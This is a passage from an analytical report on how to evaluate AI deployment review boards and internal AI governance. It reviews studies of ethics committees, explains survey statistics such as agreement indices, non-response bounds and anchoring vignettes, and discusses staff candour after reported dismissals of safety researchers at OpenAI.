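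*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), published in a peer-reviewed journal, reports a one-year evaluation of the programme. The two papers describe the same programme and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The survey results describe the first version of the ESR. Stanford HAI (2024) says that the process has changed since 2020, partly because of administrative difficulties. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues) draws on five years of running the programme.

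### Boards in hospitals, banks and other organisations

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, looked at many boards in less depth. They contacted 35 people who worked with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them in the summer of 2023. They chose technical staff over leaders because they wanted people with practical experience. The interviewees came from companies, universities, government and nonprofits.

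Eight interviewees had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms, including all four in health care and both at financial companies. Five of these boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead, and the other three could not. One person in finance said a low-risk model might get approval almost instantly, while one in health care said review could take more than a year. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely work from people whose other jobs came first. Because the boards differed so much, an average opinion of "AI review boards" across these organisations would not tell us much about any of them.

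Hadley and colleagues also asked what makes internal AI governance succeed. Ten people mentioned connecting it to bodies or procedures the organisation already had. Financial firms, for example, could add AI to their risk management system. Six people mentioned support from leaders, six mentioned receptive developers, and six mentioned an existing culture of regulation. Three thought support from leaders mattered most.

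The most common difficulty, described by 13 of the 17, was a tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven said that governance looked like a loss to the organisation because it slowed development. Three worried that companies would cut governance in a downturn. Two, one from finance and one from health care, said their organisations would not compromise on it even when it was expensive, because the well-being of customers or patients and the organisations' own reputations were at stake.

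These are counts of people who brought up a point in conversation, so the 11 who did not mention leaders may well think leaders are important. The questions covered policies, training and audits as well as boards, so the answers don't establish what makes a review board in particular succeed.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more "impactful" forms of governance. Their evidence is mainly that interviewees used boards and liked the idea. Seven of the nine people without a board thought one would be promising, but they were judging something their organisations had not tried. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a summary of earlier reviews, reports that the literature describes AI governance committees as effective. Because there are so few direct studies, this is better read as the opinion of people who write about governance than as a measured result.

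The interviewees found it hard to say whether their boards were working. Some boards counted reviews, approvals, registered tools or overdue problems, but nobody could say what number would mean success. One person in finance pointed to the lack of public failures, though an ineffective board could also avoid these through luck. Two people in health care said they gathered feedback from developers and reviewers, and one wanted to design a survey for this.

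Hadley and colleagues have a practical reason to call for better measures. One interviewee said that staff who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because ordinary performance measures reward code and efficiency. A company might therefore close a useful board because nobody could show what it had prevented.

The interviews also suggest a limit to what AI boards can borrow from IRBs. No interviewee thought an IRB was enough to ensure responsible use of AI. They said, among other reasons, that data projects are often exempt from IRB review and that IRBs aren't designed to monitor a system after deployment. A questionnaire written for IRBs will therefore probably need more questions about what happens after launch.

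*Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* includes a survey on who takes part in decisions about generative AI at American medical research centres. Of the 64 leaders invited, one from each centre, 36 gave complete answers. About 94% said that senior leaders were involved in decisions. Nurses, patients and community representatives were involved significantly less often. The survey's completion rate of 85.7% leaves out people who never agreed to take part, and the 36 answers cover only 56% of the centres invited. Each leader also answered for a whole centre, and a nurse there might have given a different account of how much say nurses had.

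*Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI* describes an Australian plan to interview a wider range of people in health care: directors, executives, clinicians with AI projects, staff of ethics offices and consumer representatives. The study is still only a plan, and its questions are about AI governance in general, so even the finished study may not show how these groups judge the same committee.

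### When the evaluator has a stake in the answer

The study with the widest range of people is *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024). It examines a data ethics committee that the elected commissioner for West Midlands Police, in England, set up in 2019 to advise the force's data laboratory on data analysis and AI projects. The committee's members include academics, lay people and police representatives. It has no budget or powers of its own, and the chief constable and the commissioner decide whether a project proceeds. The study draws on the committee's minutes and documents and on 26 interviews with committee members, laboratory staff, police and people from the community.

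They concluded that such a committee can help make police AI more valid and responsible, but only if it has a clear function, a place in the wider system of oversight, and visible support from the chief constable and the commissioner. Members also need time to understand the technology, police officers have to explain how they would use its output, and the community needs genuine representation. Support from leaders also came up in Hadley and colleagues' interviews, which makes it somewhat more credible as a general condition, although people in almost any part of an organisation will say they need more of it.

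Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chairs the committee. According to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory*, other members of the team did the interviews and analysis. That was a sensible precaution, but an interviewee who thought the committee was useless might still have hesitated to say so in a study led by its chair.

The conflict is more direct in *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), which describes a workshop at a start-up that makes AI tools for industrial training. Simon Jarvers ran the workshop as the company's AI governance officer. In November 2025, he and eight colleagues, mostly developers, spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act. They suggested ways to meet each requirement and placed these suggestions on a chart by effort and impact.

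The developers most valued requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, such as keeping logs to trace errors, and saw little value in those that mainly served auditors, such as formal technical documentation. Afterwards, one participant wrote that governance seemed "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight agreed that it competed with product quality for limited time and resources.

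The workshop participants do the same kind of work as people who would submit projects to a review board, though the workshop itself was not one. If they approached a board's forms the same way, they would take more care over questions whose purpose they understood. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026), a study of ethics review at computer security conferences, gives some support for this. The study draws on interviews with 20 researchers, including current or former chairs of ethics committees. Several warned that too many rules would encourage researchers merely to comply, for example by having a language model write a paper's ethics section. When one conference made such sections mandatory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. An AI board with a high refusal rate might likewise be refusing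 projects mainly because of missing paperwork, rather than because the products are dangerous.

Unlike the Stanford researchers, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos surveyed people before and after the workshop. But they had no comparison group, and they could not offer full anonymity to the participants, eight close colleagues who knew that the workshop's organiser would read their answers. The researchers discuss this problem. They brought in an outside co-facilitator, and Papakyriakopoulos has no connection with the company.

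We can't assume that the workshop caused even the most concrete result, the installation of a logging system. An engineer said that the team could now trace errors instead of relying on customers' incomplete descriptions, but the developers had already planned to install the system for debugging. The workshop showed them that it would also meet a legal requirement and may have sped up the work.

IBM's account of its AI Ethics Board involves no independent study. IBM reports that more than 600 suppliers had been trained in technology ethics by the end of 2023, towards a goal of 1,000, and that a catalogue based on one of the board's papers lists more than 60 risks. It also mentions a commitment to train two million people in AI by 2026. This work may be useful, but the board could have contributed to it without reviewing any products. Everyone IBM quotes sits on the board, and no engineer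 describes a project that the board changed. Stanford's panel, by comparison, disclosed that it had asked for a response on 16 of 41 proposals. A company could publish the same two figures for its own board without naming a client.

### Who is still missing

The table shows whose views each source reports.

| Source | Members | Submitters | Executives and other leaders | Affected outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
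| Bernstein and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| Hadley and colleagues | unclear | unclear | mostly no | no |
| Oswald and colleagues | yes | yes | unclear | some, from the community |
| *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* | no | no | yes, one per centre | no |
| IBM | yes, chosen by the company | no | only those on the board | no |

The entries for Hadley and colleagues are unclear because their study grouped people by sector and type of organisation, not by their relation to a board. The results may therefore not show whether praise for a board came from its members or from people who submitted work to it.

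None of these sources reports the views of company directors as a separate group. Nor do any report the views of customers harmed by a product that a board had approved, people whose projects a board refused, or teams that avoided review. Safety staff may be among Hadley and colleagues' interviewees, but we can't pick them out. Surveys of employees at frontier laboratories have covered the related topic of raising concerns, but they don't show how a particular board handled a particular launch.

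We found no published study in which members, submitters and executives rated the same AI review body with one questionnaire. We ran only three searches, two of a large archive of research papers and one of an index of medical research, so such a study may exist, and companies may have run surveys that they keep private. The West Midlands study comes closest because it includes interviews with several groups about one committee, but interviews don't provide ratings that an evaluator can compare statement by statement. The best evidence for that kind of comparison is still the survey of IRBs at American veterans' hospitals. We don't know whether members and submitters at an AI company would disagree about the same things as in that survey, or in the same direction.

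Stanford could have provided part of the answer with little extra work. The panelists, the applicants and HAI's leaders had all dealt with the same 35 seed proposals. Bernstein and colleagues could have asked all three groups the same dozen questions, with an "I don't know" option, and compared their answers on each proposal. They could also have included the six large projects, where the panel had demanded the most from people.

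## How to measure disagreement between groups

Suppose a company has a deployment review board with 10 members, and 90 submitters whose projects the board reviewed last year. Using an item from the questionnaire above, the company asks all 100 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well "can postpone a launch until a serious question has an answer" describes their board. The average rating is 6 among members and 4 among submitters. For several reasons, this two-point difference could be a wrong measure of how much the two groups disagree about the board's power.

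### Why one average misleads

Suppose a review board's ten members give it an average rating of 6 and its 90 submitters give it an average of 4. If everyone answers, the overall average is 4.2. If all ten members answer but only 18 submitters do, and those 18 also average 4, the overall average rises to 4.7. Nobody's opinion has changed. The average rises because members are 10% of the people but 36% of the replies.

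An evaluator can correct this by giving each group its true share of the population:

$$\bar y = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\bar y_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, $N$ is the total across all groups, and $\bar y_g$ is the average rating among the group's members who answered. In the example this gives 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2, the same as counting each submitter's answer five times. The correction works only if the 18 submitters who answered resemble the 72 who did not. If they might not, the evaluator can at least calculate bounds for the missing answers.

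Even a correct overall average isn't very useful here. If all ten members lost faith in the board and lowered their ratings from 6 to 2, the average would fall only from 4.2 to 3.8. The company could instead give the two groups equal weight, which would raise the original average from 4.2 to 5.0. But this would count one member's opinion as much as nine submitters' opinions, a choice that no statistical rule can justify.

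It is better to report each group separately, with the number of people asked and the number who answered. This also prevents the common mistake of reading a change in who replied as a change in opinion when comparing years. If 72 submitters reply next year instead of 18, the unweighted average will drop from 4.7 to 4.2 even if no one's opinion changes, and people will probably blame the board.

### Agreement within each group

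A group's average is more informative if its members roughly agree. The most common measure of agreement, $r_{wg}$, compares the spread of a group's ratings with the spread that people would produce by choosing numbers at random:

$$r_{wg} = 1-\frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \sigma_E^2=\frac{A^2-1}{12}$$

The variance $s^2$ is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, and $A$ is the number of response options. With seven options, $\sigma_E^2$ is 4. Complete agreement gives an $r_{wg}$ of 1, and ratings as scattered as random ones give 0.

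Suppose the ten members' ratings are 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4. Their variance is 1, so $r_{wg}$ is 0.75. Most software divides the squared distances by nine instead of ten, which would give 0.72. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) points out that this makes small groups look less united than large ones. The agreement calculations below divide by the number of people.

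The formula comes from a simple model in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias* (James, Demaree and Wolf, 1983), which treats each rating as a judgment shared by the whole group plus random error. If ratings were only error, every point on the scale would be equally likely. The formula measures agreement by how much less the actual ratings vary than they would in that case. In one of the paper's examples, ten judges whose ratings cluster near the top of a seven-point scale get 0.94. Ten judges whose ratings spread almost evenly over a five-point scale get 0.13.

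How much agreement is enough is less clear. O'Neill describes one set of guidelines in which values from 0.71 to 0.90 count as "strong" agreement. Many researchers require at least 0.70, a threshold that he traces mostly to a phone call.

A high $r_{wg}$ can also reflect a shared habit. Suppose board members are reluctant to criticise their own board, so each picks 5, 6 or 7 at random. The variance is then two thirds and $r_{wg}$ is 0.83, which is higher than in our example even though these members have no shared judgment. James and colleagues propose comparing the ratings with what a biased group would produce by chance. If we compare these members' ratings with random choices among 5, 6 and 7, agreement drops to 0. But the evaluator has to guess the bias beforehand, and O'Neill notes that any particular guess is often hard to defend.

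The maximum possible variance depends on the mean. On a seven-point scale, it is 9 when ratings average 4 but only 5 when they average 6, because those ratings are close to the top of the scale. An alternative index, $a_{wg}$, accounts for this by comparing twice the observed variance with the maximum possible at that mean. Suppose members' ratings average 6, submitters' average 4, and both groups have a variance of 1. Both then have an $r_{wg}$ of 0.75, but $a_{wg}$ is 0.60 for members and 0.78 for submitters, so submitters agree more relative to how much each group could have disagreed. O'Neill recommends reporting more than one index. For a board of ten, it may be enough to add that members' ratings were on average 0.8 points from the group's mean.

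### When an average hides a split

The 18 submitters' ratings could average 4 in very different ways. They might cluster around 4, with one rating of 2, five of 3, six of 4, five of 5 and one of 6, which gives a variance of 1. Or nine submitters might have worked on minor updates and rated the board 5, 6 or 7, while the other nine worked on major launches and rated it 1, 2 or 3. If three people gave each of those six ratings, the average would still be 4, though nobody chose 4.

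In the split group the variance is 4.67 and $r_{wg}$ is −0.17. Some researchers reset negative values to zero because they attribute them to sampling error. O'Neill thinks this loses information, because a negative value can indicate that people have clustered towards opposite ends of the scale. Resetting can also bias the index upwards. *Statistical properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement* (2001) showed this in simulations of the version that covers several statements, although the bias was negligible where agreement was high.

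The split also changes what the company should conclude about members and submitters. Members give the board an average of 6. Submitters with minor updates also give it 6, but those with major launches give it 2. The overall two-point difference between members and submitters therefore comes entirely from submitters with major launches, who rate the board four points lower than members do.

An evaluator who suspects a split can calculate the variance within each subgroup and average the two. In the example, this raises $r_{wg}$ to 0.83. But she has to choose the subgroups by something other than the ratings, such as project type. Suppose 14 people give ratings that look random, two of each number from 1 to 7, so that $r_{wg}$ is 0. If she sorts the ratings into a lower and an upper half and calculates agreement within each, the sorting alone raises $r_{wg}$ to 0.73.

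Combining statements can hide disagreement as well. The version of the index for several statements is

$$r_{wg(J)}=\frac{J(1-v)}{J(1-v)+v}$$

where $J$ is the number of statements and $v$ is the average variance divided by $\sigma_E^2$. If the variance is 2 on every statement, half of what random answers would produce, each statement alone gets 0.50. Twelve such statements together get 0.92, which the guidelines call "very strong" agreement. A company with a twelve-statement questionnaire should therefore calculate agreement for each statement, and look at a simple chart of the ratings before calculating anything.

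### Why gaps are less reliable than ratings

The company may also want to compare ideal–actual gaps, but these combine the errors of two ratings and are usually less reliable than either rating alone. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than random error.

Suppose both ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the same variance, which we can set at 1. The correlation between them is 0.5, perhaps because some people give high ratings to everything. Subtraction removes much of what the ratings have in common, so the variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. It does not remove the errors. Each rating has an error variance of 0.2, so the gap has 0.4, and only 0.6 of its variance is real. In general, when the variances are equal,

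$$\text{reliability of the gap}=\frac{\bar\rho-r}{1-r}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average reliability of the two ratings and $r$ is the correlation between them. If the correlation were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the reliability of the gap would be only 0.33.

If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the random error in one person's gap has a standard deviation of about 0.63. An engineer with a measured gap of 2 could easily have a real gap of 1 or 3, so the company shouldn't single her out as unusually dissatisfied or use her gap to predict whether she will submit her next project.

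The average gap for a group can be precise even when reliability is low. If all 90 submitters had a real gap of exactly 2, the reliability would be zero because there would be no real differences between them. But their errors would mostly cancel in the average, so the company would know quite accurately that submitters as a group wanted two points more. Low reliability is therefore a better reason to distrust comparisons between individuals than comparisons between large groups.

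The formula also assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* explains that this assumption does not follow from the usual definition of a true score. It is doubtful when people give both ratings together, as they did in the version of the IRB-RAT that Liu and colleagues translated. An engineer in a good mood may raise both ratings, so some of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the gap in our example rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If people exaggerate the contrast between the ideal and actual boards, and the errors correlate at −0.5, the reliability falls to 0.4. The company can avoid this assumption by asking some submitters the same questions two weeks later and checking how closely their gaps match.

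### When groups read a statement differently

So far we have assumed that members and submitters were answering the same question. Measurement invariance is the condition that a question means the same thing, on the same scale, to each group compared. The statement about postponing a launch may not meet this condition, because "can" has two plausible meanings. Members who know the launch procedure may take it to mean that the board has the authority to postpone, while submitters may answer based on whether the board ever does.

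Assume from here on that the submitters' ratings cluster around 4, without the split. The company replaces the statement with two, "The board has the authority to postpone a launch" and "The board postpones launches when a serious question has no answer." If both groups rate the first at 6 and the second at 4, they agreed all along that the board has a power it seldom uses, which is more useful to know than the original two-point difference.

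Statisticians describe the problem with a small model. If a statement is equally sensitive to people's opinions in both groups,

$$\bar y_m-\bar y_s=(\tau_m-\tau_s)+\lambda(\eta_m-\eta_s)$$

where $m$ and $s$ stand for members and submitters. The $\eta$ terms are the groups' real average opinions, $\lambda$ is how strongly an opinion affects the rating, and the $\tau$ terms are the ratings each group would give if their opinions were identical. With the original wording, the whole difference of 2 came from $\tau_m-\tau_s$. Researchers usually test for such differences by fitting a factor analysis to both groups and checking whether $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are the same in each.

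*A Meeting Report*, on a 2018 OECD conference, says that formal tests like these "very often reject" the assumption that people in different countries understand and answer questions the same way. Members and submitters at one company presumably have more in common than people in different countries, but they know different things about the board, and that was enough to cause the problem with "can".

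Surveys of IRBs have not settled whether staff and researchers read the statements the same way. Liu and colleagues combined responses from 176 IRB staff, 277 researchers and 17 people with both roles in one factor analysis, and did not report whether the two groups differed in this respect. Small differences between staff and researchers, such as those in the later national survey, could therefore come partly from how they read the statements.

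A board of ten is far too small for a factor analysis, so the evaluator has to ask people for examples instead. If members cite the written procedure and submitters cite a launch in March, she should rewrite the statement.

### Using anchoring vignettes to align the scales

People who understand a statement in the same way may still use the rating scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on an extreme case from health surveys. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest life expectancy and its highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar had poor medical facilities and low life expectancy, but one of the lowest rates of self-reported illness, so self-reports alone would have suggested that Bihar was healthier.

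King and colleagues proposed asking people to rate themselves and several imaginary people, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so if two groups rate them differently, the groups are probably using the scale differently. According to *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, Slovakians did better than Chinese respondents on an eye chart but rated their own eyesight lower. Correcting those ratings with vignettes gave the same order as the eye chart.

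For a review board, the vignettes would describe imaginary boards:

- **Board A** asked for a test before a launch. The product manager launched the next morning and sent the results a month later.
- **Board B** asked for two weeks to finish a test. An executive gave it one, and the product launched with the test half finished.
- **Board C** waited five weeks for a test, and the product did not launch until the board had seen the result and approved it.

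Suppose instead that members still give the reworded statement about practice a 6, and submitters still give it a 4. Inés, a member, and Tom and Leila, both submitters, rate how well the statement describes each imaginary board and their own board.

| | Inés | Tom | Leila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Board B | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Board C | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Their own board | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Position of their own board | between B and C | between B and C | between A and B |

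Tom rates every board two points lower than Inés does, but both place their own board between B and C, so they agree about the board and only use the scale differently. Leila uses the scale as Inés does but disagrees with both of them about the board, which she thinks is weaker than B. The company has a real disagreement to explain if most submitters are like Leila, but not if most are like Tom.

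To compare more people, the evaluator can turn each position into a number. Three vignettes give seven positions: below A is 1, equal to A is 2, between A and B is 3, and so on up to 7 for above C. Inés and Tom both get 5, while Leila gets 3. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* converts five-point answers into seven positions in a similar way. Each calculation uses only one person's answers, so the method works for a board of ten.

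This method doesn't give a clear result for everyone. A member might rate vignettes B and C and her own board all at 6, and then we can't tell whether her board belongs with B, with C or between them. Others might rate the vignettes in the wrong order. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for choosing vignettes and analysing the answers. A company could start by trying its vignettes on a few colleagues and replacing any that they can't tell apart.

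The method also depends on two assumptions. King and colleagues call one response consistency, meaning that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. Inés might violate it out of loyalty. Suppose she rates her own board 6 but would rate an identical board in a vignette 4. Her board would then belong between A and B, but the method would still place it between B and C. The corrected result would keep her bias but look more credible than her original rating.

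*Anchoring Vignettes* argues that the correction usually helps because the same person, with the same biases, answers both kinds of question. That assumption is reasonable when people rate their eyesight, but less so when a board member rates her own work. The evaluator could test it by disguising one of the board's real cases as a vignette, well enough that members don't recognise it, and checking whether they rate the handling it describes lower than their own board's handling of the same case.

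The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the situation in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. A submitter who has seen teams avoid review by calling a launch a "pilot" might assume that teams could avoid Board C's review in the same way. A member who has never heard of this trick would think Board C was stronger, so the two would be rating different imaginary boards. For the same reason, vignettes can't repair an ambiguous statement, so the company has to fix the wording first.

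*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions among people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. Both failed in comparisons between countries. Within countries, people understood the vignettes the same way in some places but not in others. Employees of the same company may therefore also understand a vignette differently.

Vignettes also take time, as Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. Twelve statements with ideal and actual ratings require 24 answers, and three vignettes for each statement would add 36. The company would do better to use vignettes only for one or two statements where a disagreement would affect what it does. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends asking people about themselves first, then giving them the vignettes in random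 order. In this survey, people would rate their own board before reading about A, B and C.

### Teams and repeated tests

If the 18 submitters who answered were a random selection from the 90, their average of 4 would have a margin of error of about half a point either way. But suppose they came from six teams of three. Teammates went through the same review and probably talked about it over lunch, so their answers are not 18 separate pieces of evidence. The usual adjustment is

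$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $k$ is the size of each team, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between teams. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 18 answers carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The margin of error grows to about 0.65 points, and having only six teams makes even that figure uncertain. The evaluator should therefore record which review each answer concerns, and check whether the result depends on one team.

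A long questionnaire also increases the risk of false alarms. Even if members and submitters agreed about everything, testing each statement at the usual 5% level would show a difference on about one in twenty. With 12 independent statements, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. With 27, the number that Hall and colleagues used at the veterans' hospitals, it is 75%. Answers to different statements are usually related, which lowers the exact chance but also means that false alarms tend to occur together. Five apparent differences may all come from a few submitters who were temporarily unhappy when they answered.

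The simplest protection against chance findings is to choose two or three important statements before seeing the answers and treat results on the rest as suggestions for further investigation. Another is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 12 statements, this means requiring a result that would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. With ten members, that threshold would miss most real differences, so choosing the statements in advance is better.

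### When the board's membership changes

Suppose three members who rated the board 7 leave during the year, and their three replacements rate it 4, 5 and 5. Of the seven who stay, three raise their ratings by one point and the others don't change theirs. The board's average falls from 6.0 to 5.6, although the average among those who stayed rises from 5.6 to 6.0.

The company should compare the answers of people who responded in both years, and separately report the answers of those who left and those who joined. The reasons people left also matter. If the three had resigned in protest, their ratings of 7 for the board's power to postpone would need an explanation.

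People's standards can also change. After a training course, members might lower their rating of their own board from 6 to 5 because they now expect more. Repeating the same vignettes each year would help reveal this. If members also lower Board B from 5 to 4 and Board C from 7 to 6, they still place their own board between the two. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* repeats vignettes in this way to study ratings of quality of life. It also checks whether individuals give similar ratings both times, because the average can stay the same even when people change their answers in opposite directions.

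### What to report about ten members

When all ten members answer, the company has no sampling error to estimate. Their answers may still be mistaken or dishonest, or might have been different on another day, but a sampling margin of error doesn't account for that. Testing whether ten people agree more than they would by chance isn't very useful either. *Accurate tests of statistical significance for r(WG)* (2003) found that the most common test was so conservative that it would often miss real agreement, and proposed a better one based on simulation. But the company mainly wants to know whether the members agree enough for their average to be useful, and it can see that from the ten numbers.

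A comparison that uses only the order of the answers is often the clearest. In our example, pairing every member with every submitter who answered gives 180 pairs. The member gives the higher rating in 85% of them, the submitter does in 4%, and the rest are ties. This method doesn't require the distance from 2 to 3 to mean the same as the distance from 6 to 7, but it does require both groups to understand the statement and use the scale in the same way.

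If the company can report the members' ratings without identifying anyone, it might write: "All ten members answered. Seven rated the board 6 or 7, two rated it 5, and one rated it 4. Of 90 submitters, 18 answered, and 17 of them rated it 5 or lower." It could then add what the members and submitters said when asked for examples, and how many people answered "I don't know". A director could learn more from this than from a score of 4.7, and would also see that 72 submitters had not replied.

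## Who answers, and whether they can speak freely

Suppose 60% of a company's staff answer a survey about its review board, and 70% of those who answer approve of the board. The company will probably announce 70% approval, but the people who said they approve make up only 42% of the staff (0.6 × 0.7). Another 40% didn't answer, so true approval could be anywhere from 42%, if they all disapprove, to 82%, if they all approve.

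Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who don't answer differ from those who do. Bounds like these give the largest error it could cause. With a response rate $r$ and an approval rate $p$ among those who answered,

$$rp \le \text{true approval} \le rp+(1-r)$$

The range is as wide as the share of people who didn't answer, so surveying a bigger company at the same response rate doesn't narrow it. In this example, the announced figure could be up to 28 points too high or up to 12 points too low.

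The deployment review board from the previous section is in a worse position. Only 18 of its 90 submitters answered, and their average rating was 4. The average for all 90 could be anywhere from 1.6, if the other 72 would all have given it a 1, to 6.4, if they would all have given it a 7. The board's ten members gave it an average of 6, so the answers alone don't rule out that submitters rate the board higher than its members do.

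*New Survey*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. It received 51 responses, a fairly typical rate. If 46 of the 51 agreed with a statement, that would be 90% of respondents, but agreement among all 92 experts could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The other 41 are unlikely to have held extremely different views if they were merely busy. Such differences are easier to imagine in a company where the people who didn't answer had something to fear.

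An evaluator can narrow the range by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Say the company in the first example has 200 staff, of whom 80 didn't answer. She picks 20 of the 80 at random and contacts each personally, and 18 now answer, six of whom approve. Depending on the views of the other two, between 30% and 40% of the 20 approve. Applying those rates to all 80 puts approval across the company between 54% and 58%. Sampling only 20 people adds about seven points of uncertainty in each direction, but the range is still much narrower than 42% to 82%.

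To do this, she needs a list of who has replied, kept separate from the replies. Personal contact works better with busy people than with frightened ones, who may give a safe answer just to end the call. The bounds don't account for such answers, because they hold only if everyone who answered told the truth.

### People who have left

A survey of current employees leaves out people who have left the company, even if everyone responds. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that about 16 of some 30 employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained there, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. This is one critic's count. Suppose all 16 had answered a survey, and 12 of them had approved of the company's safety review. The company could have reported 75% approval with a 100% response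 rate, but approval among the original 30 could have been anywhere from 40% to 87%, depending on the views of the 14 who had left.

The people missing from a survey can be the ones with the most unusual views. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four people who appear not to have signed, including Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, co-leader of a team on the safety of future AI systems. All four had left the company within about six months. Colleagues could read the letter, so it may not show what staff would have said in confidence, but a confidential survey of staff the following summer would have missed all four.

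Exit interviews can recover part of this. They are most useful if departing employees rate the same statements as current staff, so that the evaluator can compare the answers. The interviewer should approach everyone who leaves, including people the company dismissed, because otherwise the company can choose to hear only from those who left on good terms. The same bounds apply to leavers who decline.

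Departing employees may have strong reasons to avoid criticising their employer. The Information reports that OpenAI used to require them to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public in May 2024. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign. Few people would take that risk to speak freely in an exit interview. They would probably say more to an outside interviewer a few months later, if the company promised in writing that nothing said would affect anyone's shares.

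Former staff can also be unfair, since some have a grievance and others work for a competitor. The interviewer should ask them to describe specific events, and report their ratings separately from those of current staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI began investigating a leak in September, after a news story about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three researchers of passing information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. A week before the firings, its security team called them in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of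 the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

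The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she opened a message by mistake, reported it at once, and had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier.

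The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed others who raised concerns.

For a survey, what the remaining staff believe matters more than who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, an engineer who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders may decide to keep quiet. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the evidence is second-hand, but the reaction is plausible. Wang's worry bears even more directly on evaluation, because she fears that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans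 India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

An outside researcher who surveys staff is also a third party, so before anyone answers, the company should say in writing that staff may take part and what they must leave out. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its systems, it similarly told employees to share information with them, except in listed categories such as model architectures. Listing the exceptions probably makes people more candid about everything else, because they don't have to guess what they can't discuss.

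The three researchers also addressed an open letter to several OpenAI bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. An employee who rated those bodies that month on how they respond to dissent would probably have had this letter in mind, regardless of how the bodies had handled other cases.

### When critics organise

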